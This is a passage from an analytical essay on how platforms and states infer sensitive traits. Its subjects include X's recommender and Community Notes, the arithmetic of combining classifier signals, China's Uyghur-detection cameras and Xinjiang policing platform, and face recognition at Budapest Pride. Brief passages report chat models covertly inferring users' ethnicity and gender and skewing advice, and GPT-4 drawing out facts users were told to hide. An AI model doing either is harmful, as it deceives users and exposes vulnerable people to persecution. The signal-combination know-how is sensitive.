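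Facebook's parent company, Meta, made a larger change in January 2022, when it began removing targeting options that referred to causes, organisations or public figures connected with health, ethnicity, politics, religion or sexual orientation. This limits what advertisers can select, but Meta still holds the behavioural data from which it inferred users' interests. Advertisers can also use proxies. Cuevas and colleagues cite research showing that an advertiser could exclude many Black people by excluding anyone interested in a Black news site.

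### Four algorithms at X

X, formerly Twitter, publishes more about its systems than its competitors do. *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) compares four of X's systems, ranging from one that sorts people deliberately to one that does so as a side effect.

X sorts users most deliberately in its advertising system, which lets advertisers target or exclude people who have posted certain keywords or interacted with posts that contain them. In *When Personal Becomes Profitable*, Bouchaud (2025) examined ads that ran in Europe between September 2023 and May 2025. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund ran 63 ads in France with a list of 708 excluded terms, including words for Jews, Black people, and gay men and lesbians. Advertisers often exclude words to avoid controversy, and there is no sign that the fund learned who the excluded users were, but X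 still had to separate those users from the rest to apply the list.

X's own policy forbids advertisers from using keywords this way. In July 2025, nine civil society groups complained to regulators in France, Germany and the Netherlands that X had broken EU law by allowing it, according to CADE's *Civil society groups file DSA complaint against X*.

Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, has to infer people's views to work. Volunteers rate notes that correct or add context to posts, and X publishes the notes that volunteers with different viewpoints find helpful. To identify these notes, an algorithm places each volunteer on a scale based on their past ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the scale in 13 countries and found that it matched the political scales used in surveys, although nobody had programmed it to.

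The scale captures whatever best predicts who will agree with whom. In a country divided mainly by religion or ethnicity, it might therefore capture that division instead, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not report testing this. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) adds that the output of a system built with only one scale cannot show whether people also differ in other ways.

As far as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti know, the system that recommends accounts to follow was not instructed to infer users' politics. It describes each user with a list of numbers, much as Kosinski and colleagues did. One direction in these numbers corresponded to whether people were on the left or the right, and no combination of age, gender and interests could account for it. The system had learned this because political views affect whom people follow and what they respond to. Removing that direction made the recommendations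 more politically diverse and left them just as relevant.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's evidence comes from one platform, so it cannot support their claim that any model optimised for engagement will learn people's politics. They did not test for religion or sexual orientation, but the likes study found that ordinary behaviour carries information about both, so a recommender could well learn them too.

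They also report that conversational AI models, including GPT-5, infer ethnicity from a user's name and gender from the sports they play, and that these hidden inferences can affect the career advice users get. X's chatbot, Grok, had a "romance" persona instructed to find out the user's sexual orientation.

X can also use Grok less visibly, to label posts by political leaning. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how X's published code selects posts. If X switches the labelling feature on, Grok labels each candidate post as left, right or neutral. The system can then log how many posts of each kind it showed a particular user, along with that user's ID.

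According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the published code that used it to rank posts. The logging is off by default, but X does not publish its live settings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it keeps these records or what else it uses them for. If it does keep them, a government that could force X to hand them over would learn the political leaning of what each user reads without running its own model.

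## Error rates and the effect of combining signals

The share of people on a persecutor's list who have the sensitive attribute depends on how common the attribute is in the population, how high the persecutor sets the threshold for flagging someone, and what other data the persecutor has.

### One signal

Suppose 3% of the people in a city of one million have a sensitive attribute. A classifier flags 80% of those who have it and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

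| | Have the attribute | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24,000 | 97,000 | 121,000 |
| Not flagged | 6,000 | 873,000 | 879,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier classifies about 90% of the city's residents correctly, but only 24,000 of the 121,000 people it flags have the attribute, a precision of about 20%.

Working with odds, as in the example of the Edinburgh cyclist, gives the same answer and makes it easier to add more evidence later. Before anyone runs the classifier, the odds that a random resident has the attribute are 3 to 97. A flag is 8 times as common among people with the attribute (80%) as among people without it (10%), so its likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying gives odds of 24 to 97, and 24 / (24 + 97) is again about 20%. In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate and $LR$ the likelihood ratio:

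$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times LR$$

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses this formula to criticise software that American courts use to predict violent reoffending. At a base rate of 3%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time and 291 to be right 90% of the time. Pollanen estimates that the courts' tools have ratios of only 2 to 6.

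In a neighbourhood where 30% of people have the attribute, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 77%, so a persecutor can also make a list more accurate by choosing whom to screen.

### Several signals

Suppose the persecutor has a second and a third signal, each as strong as the first, and flags only people who trigger all three. Suppose the signals are also independent, so that among people with the attribute, triggering one signal doesn't change the chance of triggering another, and the same is true among people without it. Each signal a person triggers then multiplies the odds that they have the attribute by 8.

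| Signals required | Odds | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 to 97 | 24,000 | 97,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 192 to 97 | 19,200 | 9,700 | 66% |
| 3 | 1,536 to 97 | 15,360 | 970 | 94% |

Three mediocre signals are enough for a list that is nearly all correct, although it misses almost half of the group.

Real signals overlap, so precision rises more slowly. Suppose the first signal comes from phone locations and the second from shopping records. Someone without the attribute who lives in the group's main neighbourhood may well trigger both. If the second signal flags 90% of the people whom the first flagged correctly and 40% of those it flagged wrongly, it multiplies the odds by only 2.25, and precision reaches 36% instead of 66%. A second signal that repeated the first would leave precision at 20%.

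Long series of similar records overlap especially heavily. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, estimates that $k$ readings taken over time provide only about as much information as $k/(2\tau)$ independent ones, where $\tau$ measures how many readings the correlation lasts. With a $\tau$ of 10, a thousand location readings are equivalent to about 50 independent ones.

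The error rate also depends on whether a system requires particular signals or accepts any combination. Pollanen imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 1 in 30 decillion (a decillion is a 1 followed by 33 zeros). But if matching any 15 of the 1,000 is enough, the system flags about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. By the same formula, doubling the number of attributes while still requiring only 15 matches would increase this to about 83,000.

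Pollanen presents the 226 false alerts as a failure, and they are one if the system is looking for a handful of terrorists. But that many false alerts would do much less to protect a minority that makes up 3% of the city. If the system found even a tenth of the group's 30,000 members, with the same number of false alerts, 93% of the people it flagged would be members.

### Moving the threshold

Whoever runs a classifier chooses the threshold score above which to flag people. The table adds two other plausible thresholds to the one-signal example.

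| Threshold | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28,500 | 291,000 | 1,500 | 9% |
| Original | 24,000 | 97,000 | 6,000 | 20% |
| High | 9,000 | 9,700 | 21,000 | 48% |

In their study of dating-site photographs, Kosinski and Wang ranked 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, by the classifier's score. The top 100 included 47 gay men, the top 30 included 23, and the top 10 included nine. Precision rose from 47% to 90% as the list got shorter, while the share of the 70 gay men included fell from 67% to 13%. The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality* cautions that accuracy outside the lab would be much lower. With only 10 men in the shortest list, one more mistake would also have cut precision there to 80%.

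Even a weak classifier can sometimes produce a short list with high precision if its threshold is set high. Pollanen objects that a court tool with such a high threshold would miss most of the people who go on to commit violence. That is a serious defect in a court tool, but it doesn't matter to police who want a dozen arrests to frighten a community.

### Does inaccuracy make these tools harmless?

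In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang claimed that a classifier could distinguish convicted criminals from other Chinese men by their ID photographs. After an outcry, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) pointed to the base rate. The classifier flagged 89% of the convicted men and 7% of the others. Taking China's crime rate as 0.36%, Wu and Zhang calculated that a flagged man had only a 4.39% chance of breaking the law, and hoped this would "put many of our critics at ease".

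The arithmetic is correct, and Wu and Zhang strongly opposed any practical use of their classifier. But low precision is reassuring only if the people using the list care whether each person on it was classified correctly.

Stalin's police often did not require accuracy before arresting people. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, report that Stalin told citizens to denounce suspected enemies even if they were right only 5% of the time. In 1937 and 1938 the secret police also ran operations against ethnic minorities. In the operation against Germans, they arrested 4,142 people in the Perm region, of whom only 390 were German, a precision of 9%. This is less than half the precision of the classifier in the example.

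Gregory and colleagues also built a model of why a dictator might knowingly repress innocent people. In the model, enemies make up a share $\alpha$ of the population, and the dictator fears a revolt unless that share falls to a tolerable level, $\theta$. If $p$ is the precision of the secret police's labels, the share of the population the dictator must eliminate is:

$$m = \frac{\alpha - \theta}{p - \theta}$$

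Suppose the 30,000 people in the example are the dictator's enemies, and the dictator can tolerate enemies making up 2% of the remaining population. With a precision of 20%, the dictator eliminates about 56,000 people, 45,000 of them innocent. With a precision of 94%, the total is about 11,000, including about 650 innocent people. Worse information thus leads to more victims. But in the model, better information also makes repression more attractive relative to holding elections, so greater accuracy does not necessarily reduce the danger.

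Gregory and colleagues compared the model with only three campaigns in one country, which they say can show that the evidence is consistent with the model but cannot test the model statistically. The model also describes a ruler who fears being overthrown, so it may not fit a government that punishes apostasy out of conviction. Some persecutors do care about errors. For example, certain Chinese police documents require minimum accuracy levels.

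A persecutor who wants accurate results can still use an inaccurate classifier to decide whom to search. In the example, if police searched the phones of 121,000 random people, they would reach about 3,600 people with the attribute. If they searched the 121,000 people the classifier flagged, they would reach 24,000. The searches give police another signal, perhaps a much stronger one, and they can then release the people who were flagged by mistake. Those people have still been searched, which may expose other secrets.

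Officials may also treat a flag as proof because they misunderstand the numbers. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) uses a well-known medical problem to illustrate the mistake. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there will be about one true positive and 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Many people assume it is almost certain.

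Counting people instead of quoting percentages makes the mistake easier to avoid. Pollanen proposes printing such counts on court risk reports, for example that a flag is right about 1 time in 9. This warning could help a judge who wants to get the case right, but it would not stop one who has already decided to convict.

### Do errors hold autocrats back?

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, that errors limit what autocrats can do with AI. They describe "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", in which a low threshold for flagging people catches innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. In their view, regimes therefore swing between tightening and abruptly loosening control.

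They expect the dilemma to outlast improvements in AI, partly because dissidents are rare. If only ten people in a million are real threats, a system that is 99% accurate will find most of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's zero-covid policy. Health apps gave people a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. Some people got red codes without a clear explanation or any workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Nationwide protests broke out that November, and the government lifted many restrictions on 7 December. Anastasopoulos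 and Lian also cite Iran, which installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the hijab rules but could not stop women from defying the rules.

These cases show that surveillance doesn't guarantee obedience, but they are weaker evidence that classification errors constrain a regime. The Henan officials reportedly changed the codes on purpose. Many of the protesters in November objected to the lockdowns themselves, which would have been unpopular even with perfect codes. In Iran, the women defied the rules openly, so detecting them didn't require inferring anything hidden. As Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge, the regime also survived the huge protests of January 2026 through extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people.

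The argument is weaker still when the target is a minority. The health codes affected nearly everyone, which gave people a shared grievance. A campaign against a small religious group may have the majority's support, and its mistakes may mostly affect people who live near the group or resemble it. Pollanen uses a constructed example to show how uneven errors can be. Two groups have the same base rate of 3%, but the authorities watch one more closely, so its innocent members accumulate more suspicious records. The same classifier finds 62% of the true cases in both groups, but its precision is 64% in the less-watched group and 11% in the more closely watched one.

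Minorities are also much easier to find than the rare dissidents in the essay's calculation. In the city where 3% have the attribute, a 99% accurate system would flag 29,700 people correctly and 9,700 wrongly, a precision of 75%.

There is better evidence that repression itself makes AI less accurate. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that people who fear the state hide what they think, which leaves less useful information in AI training data. An earlier abstract of Yang's, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data. AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression, and the drop was larger during crises. More data did not easily fix the problem, although data from freer countries helped.

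Yang's finding probably applies to some sensitive attributes, since apostates and gay people in hostile countries also hide. But it concerns censorship, and people can control what they say more easily than their location records or what their friends reveal.

Other research suggests that AI strengthens autocrats despite its errors. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that the Chinese state's efforts to suppress unrest led the AI firms it hired to innovate more, and concluded that this innovation entrenches the regime.

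A regime's need for people to carry out its orders may constrain it more. Lian argues in a later article, summarised in Journal of Democracy's *Jie (Jason) Lian*, that a regime's agents can shirk, defect or disobey however much the regime sees. AI might weaken that constraint too. In *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, Truex quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI-enabled autocracies would no longer be limited by how inhumane people are willing to be.

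### What follows for defenders

Removing one signal helps most when few others remain. If someone shows five independent signals like those in the example, the chance that they have the attribute is 99.9%. Removing one signal lowers it only to 99.2%, and removing a second lowers it to 94%. Removing a third and a fourth lowers it to 66% and then 20%. When signals overlap, removing one helps even less, because the others may carry the same information. Deleting one revealing post may therefore do little to protect someone with a long public history, but it may help someone who has left few traces a lot. Preventing a persecutor from linking separate datasets can remove many signals at once.

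Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend publicising the failures of these systems, because people who believe that the state sees everything censor themselves. Publicising failures could reduce fear and may help defendants whose judges are willing to listen. But it doesn't take anyone off a list, and police who only want to know whose phone to search can keep using a classifier that everyone knows is usually wrong. It can also falsely reassure the people at risk, since a persecutor may be able to combine several weak signals into a stronger one.

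## How states use these inferences

China is the best-documented case of a state that infers ethnicity and acts on it. Its main targets are the Uyghurs, most of whom live in the north-western region of Xinjiang. In 2019 Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* cited credible estimates that the authorities there were holding up to a million people in political education camps. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region. Much of the evidence comes from product manuals, test reports and calls for bids that Chinese companies and police forces left on public websites.

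### Uyghur detection in police cameras

Uyghur detection software estimates from a face whether someone is Uyghur. It is a form of biometric categorisation and does not need to identify the person. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021) explains that companies often market it as an extension of face recognition, but that developers have to build it separately. They need thousands of photographs labelled as Uyghur or not, which probably take thousands of hours to prepare.

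The Chinese state could get such labels more easily, because it issues identity cards that carry both a photograph and the holder's ethnicity. It isn't publicly known whether developers used those photographs. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, advertised jobs labelling images and video at a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute", inside an armed police camp in the regional capital. Applicants had to be Han, the majority ethnic group. When reporters asked about the advertisements, Hikvision deleted them and said the institute did not exist. Healy could not establish which products the labels were for.

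The best-known document is a confidential test report that Huawei left on its European website, as IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes. IPVM is an American research and media organisation that covers the surveillance industry, and Healy works there. In January 2018, Huawei and the face recognition company Megvii checked whether Megvii's software would run on Huawei's equipment. They listed a "Uyghur alarm" among the software's basic functions and recorded that it had passed. Healy collected similar documents from other companies:

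| Company | Document | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Megvii | Test report, January 2018 | Alarm for Uyghur faces |
| Hikvision | Camera product page, found in November 2019 | Estimates ethnicity, with Uyghur and Han as examples |
| Dahua | Company document, December 2019 | "Real-time Uyghur warnings" for police |
| SenseTime | Patent filing, July 2019 | Sorts faces by ethnicity, including Han and Uyghur |
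| Tiandy | Programmers' kit, July 2020 | Sorts faces into "yellow", "black", "white" and Uyghur |
| Alibaba | Programmers' guide | Checks whether a face in online content is Uyghur |

Dahua's software sends the police a report whenever it classifies a face on camera as Uyghur. SenseTime described a tool for searching footage, for example for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard. Alibaba's check for Uyghurs was part of a content filter, so its customers could have used it to flag videos of Uyghurs for review or removal. Patents and manuals show what companies could build or hoped to sell, but not how the police used these tools.

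### What the police asked for

Police forces requested this function in writing. In 2017 China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, drafted a standard for face recognition in surveillance systems that included "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The ministry never published that draft. In a national standard it published the same year, it asked for systems that detect "ethnicity" and "skin color" but named no group. The published standard is officially only a recommendation, but a supplier of the standards advises treating such recommendations as mandatory.

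Healy thinks that "ethnicity" in these standards is shorthand for "Uyghur". Several calls for bids support this reading. The city of Yulin wanted cameras that could distinguish Uyghur from Han faces, and a project in Gansu province was to label every captured face automatically with age, gender and ethnicity (Han or Uyghur).

In 2019 IPVM listed 12 government projects from the previous two years that required Uyghur detection, none of them in Xinjiang. They ranged from a district of Beijing to a rural county in Fujian. Most of the buyers were police departments, and one was a court. There were almost certainly more projects, since many project documents never appear online or soon disappear.

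The 2017 draft required an accuracy of only 70%, while Hikvision promised at least 90% on its product page. Neither figure is a published test result. Hikvision's figure also covered gender, glasses, masks and beards, which are easier to recognise. IPVM expected serious errors with Uyghur detection because the detection relies on subtle differences between faces and street footage is often poor.

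Even at the higher accuracy, most of the software's flags in eastern China would be wrong. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who pass a camera there is Uyghur, and that the software correctly classifies 90% of Uyghurs and 90% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 passers-by, it would flag 90 Uyghurs and 9,990 other people, so less than 1% of its flags would be correct. With 70% accuracy, only about 1 flag in 430 would be correct. In a town in Xinjiang where 80% of people are Uyghur, 97% of the flags would be correct with 90% accuracy, but the police could already assume that most people there were Uyghur. The flags are therefore least reliable where the police would learn the most from a correct one.

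Software that flags members of a minority by their features can be useful to states even when it makes mistakes, because an officer can check a flagged person's identity card in seconds. People from other minorities with similar features would then face extra checks, even though the software was never meant to target them.

### Why infer ethnicity when identity cards state it?

A camera can classify thousands of passers-by at a distance, without their knowledge, and record when and where each person it labels Uyghur went past, whereas an officer has to stop someone to read their identity card. The camera can do this even if the image is too poor to match to a name, or if the person is from another province and not in the local police database.

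ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) reports that Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student, knew that outside her own police precinct she should pretend to have forgotten her card and act like a wealthy Han student who couldn't be bothered with mall security. At a mall checkpoint in the summer of 2019, she forgot to do this, put her card on the scanner and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded, and the guards pulled her aside.

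Guards at the checkpoint could learn her ethnicity from her identity card, so they did not need to infer it. Her usual trick worked because they judged her by her manner and let her pass without showing the card. Software that classified her ethnicity from her face across the hall might have made the trick fail.

Face recognition could eventually make ethnicity detection redundant, because police who can match every face on the street to an identity record can look up each person's ethnicity. But matching requires a clear image and access to a very large database, while a classifier needs only the image. Alibaba's filter also worked on online videos, which may show people who have no Chinese identity card.

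### Denials, withdrawals and evidence of use

Huawei told IPVM that the Megvii report was "simply a test and it has not seen real-world application". It later said it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. Huawei deleted the report from its website. Its head of communications in Denmark resigned, saying he could not explain the alarms.

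China's Foreign Ministry called IPVM's article "purely slander". It said that face recognition in public places helps prevent crime, goes no further than in America and Europe, and does not target any particular ethnic group. The last claim is hard to reconcile with documents in which Chinese companies and police departments name a specific ethnic group.

Hikvision admitted that the function had existed. It told a Danish newspaper, in a statement quoted in IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*, that it had removed a recognition function through a software update and that the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group". It offered no proof of the removal. Hikvision had sold one function that identified Uyghurs and another that labelled people only as "ethnic minority" or not, so it may have removed only the second. An unnamed source had told The New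 York Times that Hikvision began phasing out minority recognition in 2018, but the camera was still on its website in November 2019.

IPVM sometimes overstates what it found. Its article on Huawei says that a dozen police departments were deploying Uyghur detection, but the cited projects only required the function, and IPVM acknowledged that it did not know which company would supply it. Such a requirement does not establish deployment, because a call for bids can fail and a supplier can deliver a camera that never performs as promised.

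The strongest evidence that police have used the software is the New York Times investigation of April 2019. As Healy summarises it, the system looked for Uyghurs by their appearance and kept records of their movements for the police to search. The newspaper reported that police in one city in central China had screened faces 500,000 times in a month to see whether people were Uyghur. There is no public figure for how many people the police stopped or arrested because of the software.

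### From behaviour to alerts in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to detain. The system collects data about everyone in the region and flags people it treats as suspicious. Police could not choose whom to detain by ethnicity alone, because about half of the region's people belong to the targeted groups. CETC, a state-owned military contractor that also controls Hikvision, built the platform.

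Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's mobile app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. Officials use the app to send in information and receive orders. The central system gets data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones, and officials add details during home visits, such as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. The system links all of this to the person's identity card number.

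When something looks abnormal, the platform sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. The official visits the person or their relatives, asks the questions on the screen, sometimes searches a phone, and reports whether the person seems suspicious. The system then helps generate lists of people whom officials evaluate for detention. It can also restrict someone's movements, because some checkpoints receive its warnings in real time.

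Many of the rules are simple. If the person driving a car is not its registered owner, for example, the system prompts an official to find out why. It can also trigger an investigation of someone who uses more electricity than normal, leaves their registered area without permission, or is related to someone with a new phone number. The app also prompts officials to record whether someone uses any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch found no sign in the app of the sophisticated analysis that the authorities advertise, though the central system could be more advanced.

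Most of these rules do not mention ethnicity or religion, but some cover people who donate to mosques or preach the Quran without permission. One of the app's built-in test examples describes a fictional suspect who keeps appearing in inappropriate places and shows "strong religiousness". Identity cards list a person's ethnicity but not how devout they are or what they think of the government, so the platform tries to infer both, among other things.

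Rules that apply to everyone can still be used to persecute people. The authorities chose to run this system in a region with a large Muslim population, during a campaign of mass detention of Turkic Muslims. An official document told the police that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Most of the rules leave out ethnicity, but whoever decides which flagged people to detain can still take it into account.

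Kondi (2026), an analyst at the Washington research group C4ADS, writes in *Hardwired Repression* that the system's triggers also include whether someone "looks Uyghur". Kondi cites Human Rights Watch's report and leaked police files. If this is correct, the platform uses inferred ethnicity directly, at least in some cases.

The Chinese government says that it uses mass surveillance to fight terrorism. Xinjiang has had violent attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, and Beijing said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. But the app rarely refers to terrorism, and many of the behaviours it flags have no clear connection with violence. Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information on real terrorism was not a central aim of the system.

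The app is much better evidence than a call for bids, because officials used it and it contains the instructions they received. But Human Rights Watch had no password and could not connect to the servers, so it couldn't see how often each rule led to an alert or how many alerts led to detention. The copy also dates from November 2017. Kondi writes that the authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and moved towards forced labour, while surveillance continued.

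In 2017 the system took a lot of work to run. The authorities had been sending 200,000 officials from government bodies and state companies to visit families and collect information. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard to meet the platform's requirements that their eyes were red with tiredness. The app scored officials on their performance, and those who fell short, especially minority officials, risked detention themselves. An LLM could now do some of this work, such as reading visit reports or writing follow-up questions.

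### Uyghur students in Hangzhou

Police elsewhere have ordered similar but smaller systems. In January 2022 the counter-terrorism department in Hangzhou, a city of 11 million people in eastern China, asked for software to monitor "people of concern", a category that included all Uyghur university students. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes the tender and the winning bid.

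The software was to calculate a terrorism risk score for each person and alert the police to "abnormal" behaviour, which included certain online searches and purchases, staying in hotels, and gathering at religious sites. The police said the project was needed to protect the 2023 Asian Games.

Universities were to report which students were Uyghur, so the police did not have to infer it. The software estimated whether a student was dangerous, starting from the assumption that every Uyghur student might be. Another function, closer to attribute inference, was meant to use people's activities and movements to find "suspected" members of sensitive groups who had not registered with the police.

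The winning bidder priced the part for tracking students at 164,000 yuan, or about $23,000. The low price suggests that the supplier mainly planned to connect data the police already had. The documents show that the police went beyond calling for bids and chose a supplier. They don't show how well the system worked or whether anyone lost their freedom because of it. OpenAI has since banned an account that sought ChatGPT's help with a proposal for tracking Uyghurs.

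### Procurement records up to 2026

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), also written for C4ADS, is the most recent large survey of such purchases. It covers procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong between December 2013 and January 2026, with dates varying by region. According to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), C4ADS reviewed 346,298 records, nearly half of them from Inner Mongolia.

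That total includes everything from school computers to traffic lights. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that C4ADS looked for surveillance contracts by searching for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagging records that contained at least two. In Xinjiang, this left 368 contracts, about 0.3% of the region's records. Police departments were the listed buyers in 55 of them.

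Kondi concludes that police departments are the main buyers of surveillance equipment and are acquiring biometric tools that use AI. The Xinjiang figures fit this only loosely, since police account for 15% of the flagged contracts there, though they may still be the largest single type of buyer. C4ADS warns that the most sensitive contracts may never appear online and that comparisons between regions are only indicative.

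The search terms cover surveillance in general, so most of these contracts may not involve inferring ethnicity. But Tatlow and Feng list "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm" as part of the surveillance system's vocabulary, and that phrase plainly does refer to inferring ethnicity. They do not report how many contracts contain it or when the latest was signed. The phrase covers every minority, whereas the earlier documents mostly singled out Uyghurs.

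ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an earlier survey of similar evidence, drew a more cautious conclusion. It examined some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020 and described an unprecedented spending spree, but found coordination between the resulting systems "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain. Connecting a camera to other agencies' data is harder than buying one, because it requires cooperation between offices that may have little reason to help each other.

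Some newer equipment tracks people whom the authorities have already identified. Kondi's *Hardwired Repression* describes an October 2024 contract for 15 Hikvision face recognition devices at a vocational school in Xinjiang. The devices would monitor students' meals and movements and send an alert with a photograph when someone broke a curfew. No public source confirms that the project was completed. The contract also listed ordinary gaming graphics cards, which American export controls on AI chips do not cover. Recognising faces needs so little computing power that restricting the most advanced chips will not prevent it.

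### Minority languages and the ethnic unity law

Monitoring what people write used to require staff who could read their language. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that China is developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to help the state monitor communications. Writing in Uyghur is already strong evidence of a person's ethnicity, but the models could also estimate the person's religious and political views, which an identity card doesn't show.

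The demand for such monitoring has probably grown since July 2026, when China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress took effect. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents to instil ideas that are "not conducive to" ethnic unity. By its terms, it also applies to people abroad, whether or not they are Chinese citizens. Beijing says the law is meant to build a sense of "national community" (Wei, 2026, *Why China's ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation*). The EU and the United States have criticised it.

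*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) examines what China's ethnic unity law means for AI. Article 31, which mentions AI, includes a duty to delete and report prohibited content. Article 15 promotes the digitalisation of minority languages, which would produce more text for training models. Under Article 52, local governments must strengthen the "early warning" of risks in ethnic affairs. The article doesn't require them to use AI, but Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could do this work on the scale the law requires. Eight UN human rights experts had written to Beijing about the law in April, but none of their concerns mentioned AI.

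Platforms already had to remove posts that incite ethnic hatred or undermine ethnic unity. The new law also covers what happens at home and directs officials to find risks before anything happens. For this early warning, officials have to infer what someone believes or may do from harmless things they have said. A mother who teaches her children Mongolian songs has broken no rule about hate speech, but software looking for "risks" might still flag her messages.

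Lopez and Ottinger think AI is worse at policing minority languages than most observers assume. The models they tested wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked, which suggests that developers had done little to teach them what the law forbids in those languages. They also found that the state had made progress in building minority-language data, but that this data was not reaching commercial models.

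This test is only indirect evidence about surveillance. A model that fails to refuse a request may still be good at detecting forbidden content, and the police may use models that the public cannot test. Errors offer limited protection to people who write in these languages. A model that is weak in Kazakh will miss some forbidden posts, but it may also flag innocent ones, and few officials will be able to read the original and correct the mistake.

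### Face recognition at Pride in Hungary

While China infers ethnicity from people's faces, Hungary let police use face recognition to identify anyone at a banned Pride march, where attendance can be a proxy for sexual orientation. In March 2025, its parliament banned gatherings that broke a 2021 law against showing homosexuality to minors, a measure aimed at Pride marches. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Critics argued that the use of face recognition also breached the EU's AI Act.

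The software only had to match a face in the crowd to an official photograph, not estimate anyone's sexual orientation. But a list of people who attended Pride is easy to misuse as a list of gay people and their supporters. An employer or relative who saw it might not care about the difference, and a letter about a fine could expose someone who had not come out to anyone.

Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 after the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event. Well over 100,000 people came, far more than in earlier years, many of them to protest against the ban. Attendance is much weaker evidence of sexual orientation when so many people join. For example, gay people might be 20 times as likely as others to attend a small march, but only three times as likely to attend a very large one. The large turnout also made it impractical to fine everyone, and the police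 announced afterwards that they would not pursue participants.

Prosecutors charged Karácsony over the march. Viktor Orbán's government, which had introduced the ban, then lost the April 2026 election. In a separate case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law underlying the ban violated EU law, and prosecutors dropped the Pride charges.

A judgment of that kind obliges Hungary to change its law, but the ban stays on the statute book until parliament repeals it. Repeal would not delete any images of the marchers that the police had kept. The law already allowed fines in 2025, but mass defiance and official reluctance stopped them. People who want to attend a small march in a provincial town cannot count on either.

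### Dating-app entrapment in Egypt

States can persecute people without AI inference, as in the dating-app entrapment that OpenGlobalRights reports from Egypt. An officer or informer sets up a profile, chats with someone and arranges to meet, and the police arrest the person who turns up. They can then search the person's phone for messages and photographs to use as evidence, and for the names of other people.

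Tools that hide clues in public posts don't protect against this, because victims tell the officer their orientation themselves, believing they are talking to another gay person. However, each conversation takes an officer's time, which limits how many people the police can reach.

LLMs could weaken that limit, because one program can hold many conversations at once, though the police would still have to make the arrests. In Staab and colleagues' simulated chats, GPT-4 drew out facts that users had been told to hide. This would be easier for an AI profile on a dating app, since people go there to talk about what the police want to know.

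### Face classifiers for sexual orientation

No state is publicly known to have used a face classifier to find gay people, the use that the Stanford study of dating-site photographs warned about in 2017. One likely reason is that police have simpler methods. A phone search or a fake profile can give them messages to show a judge, whereas a classifier produces only a score. The labelled photographs needed to train a classifier are also scarce in a country that punishes homosexuality.

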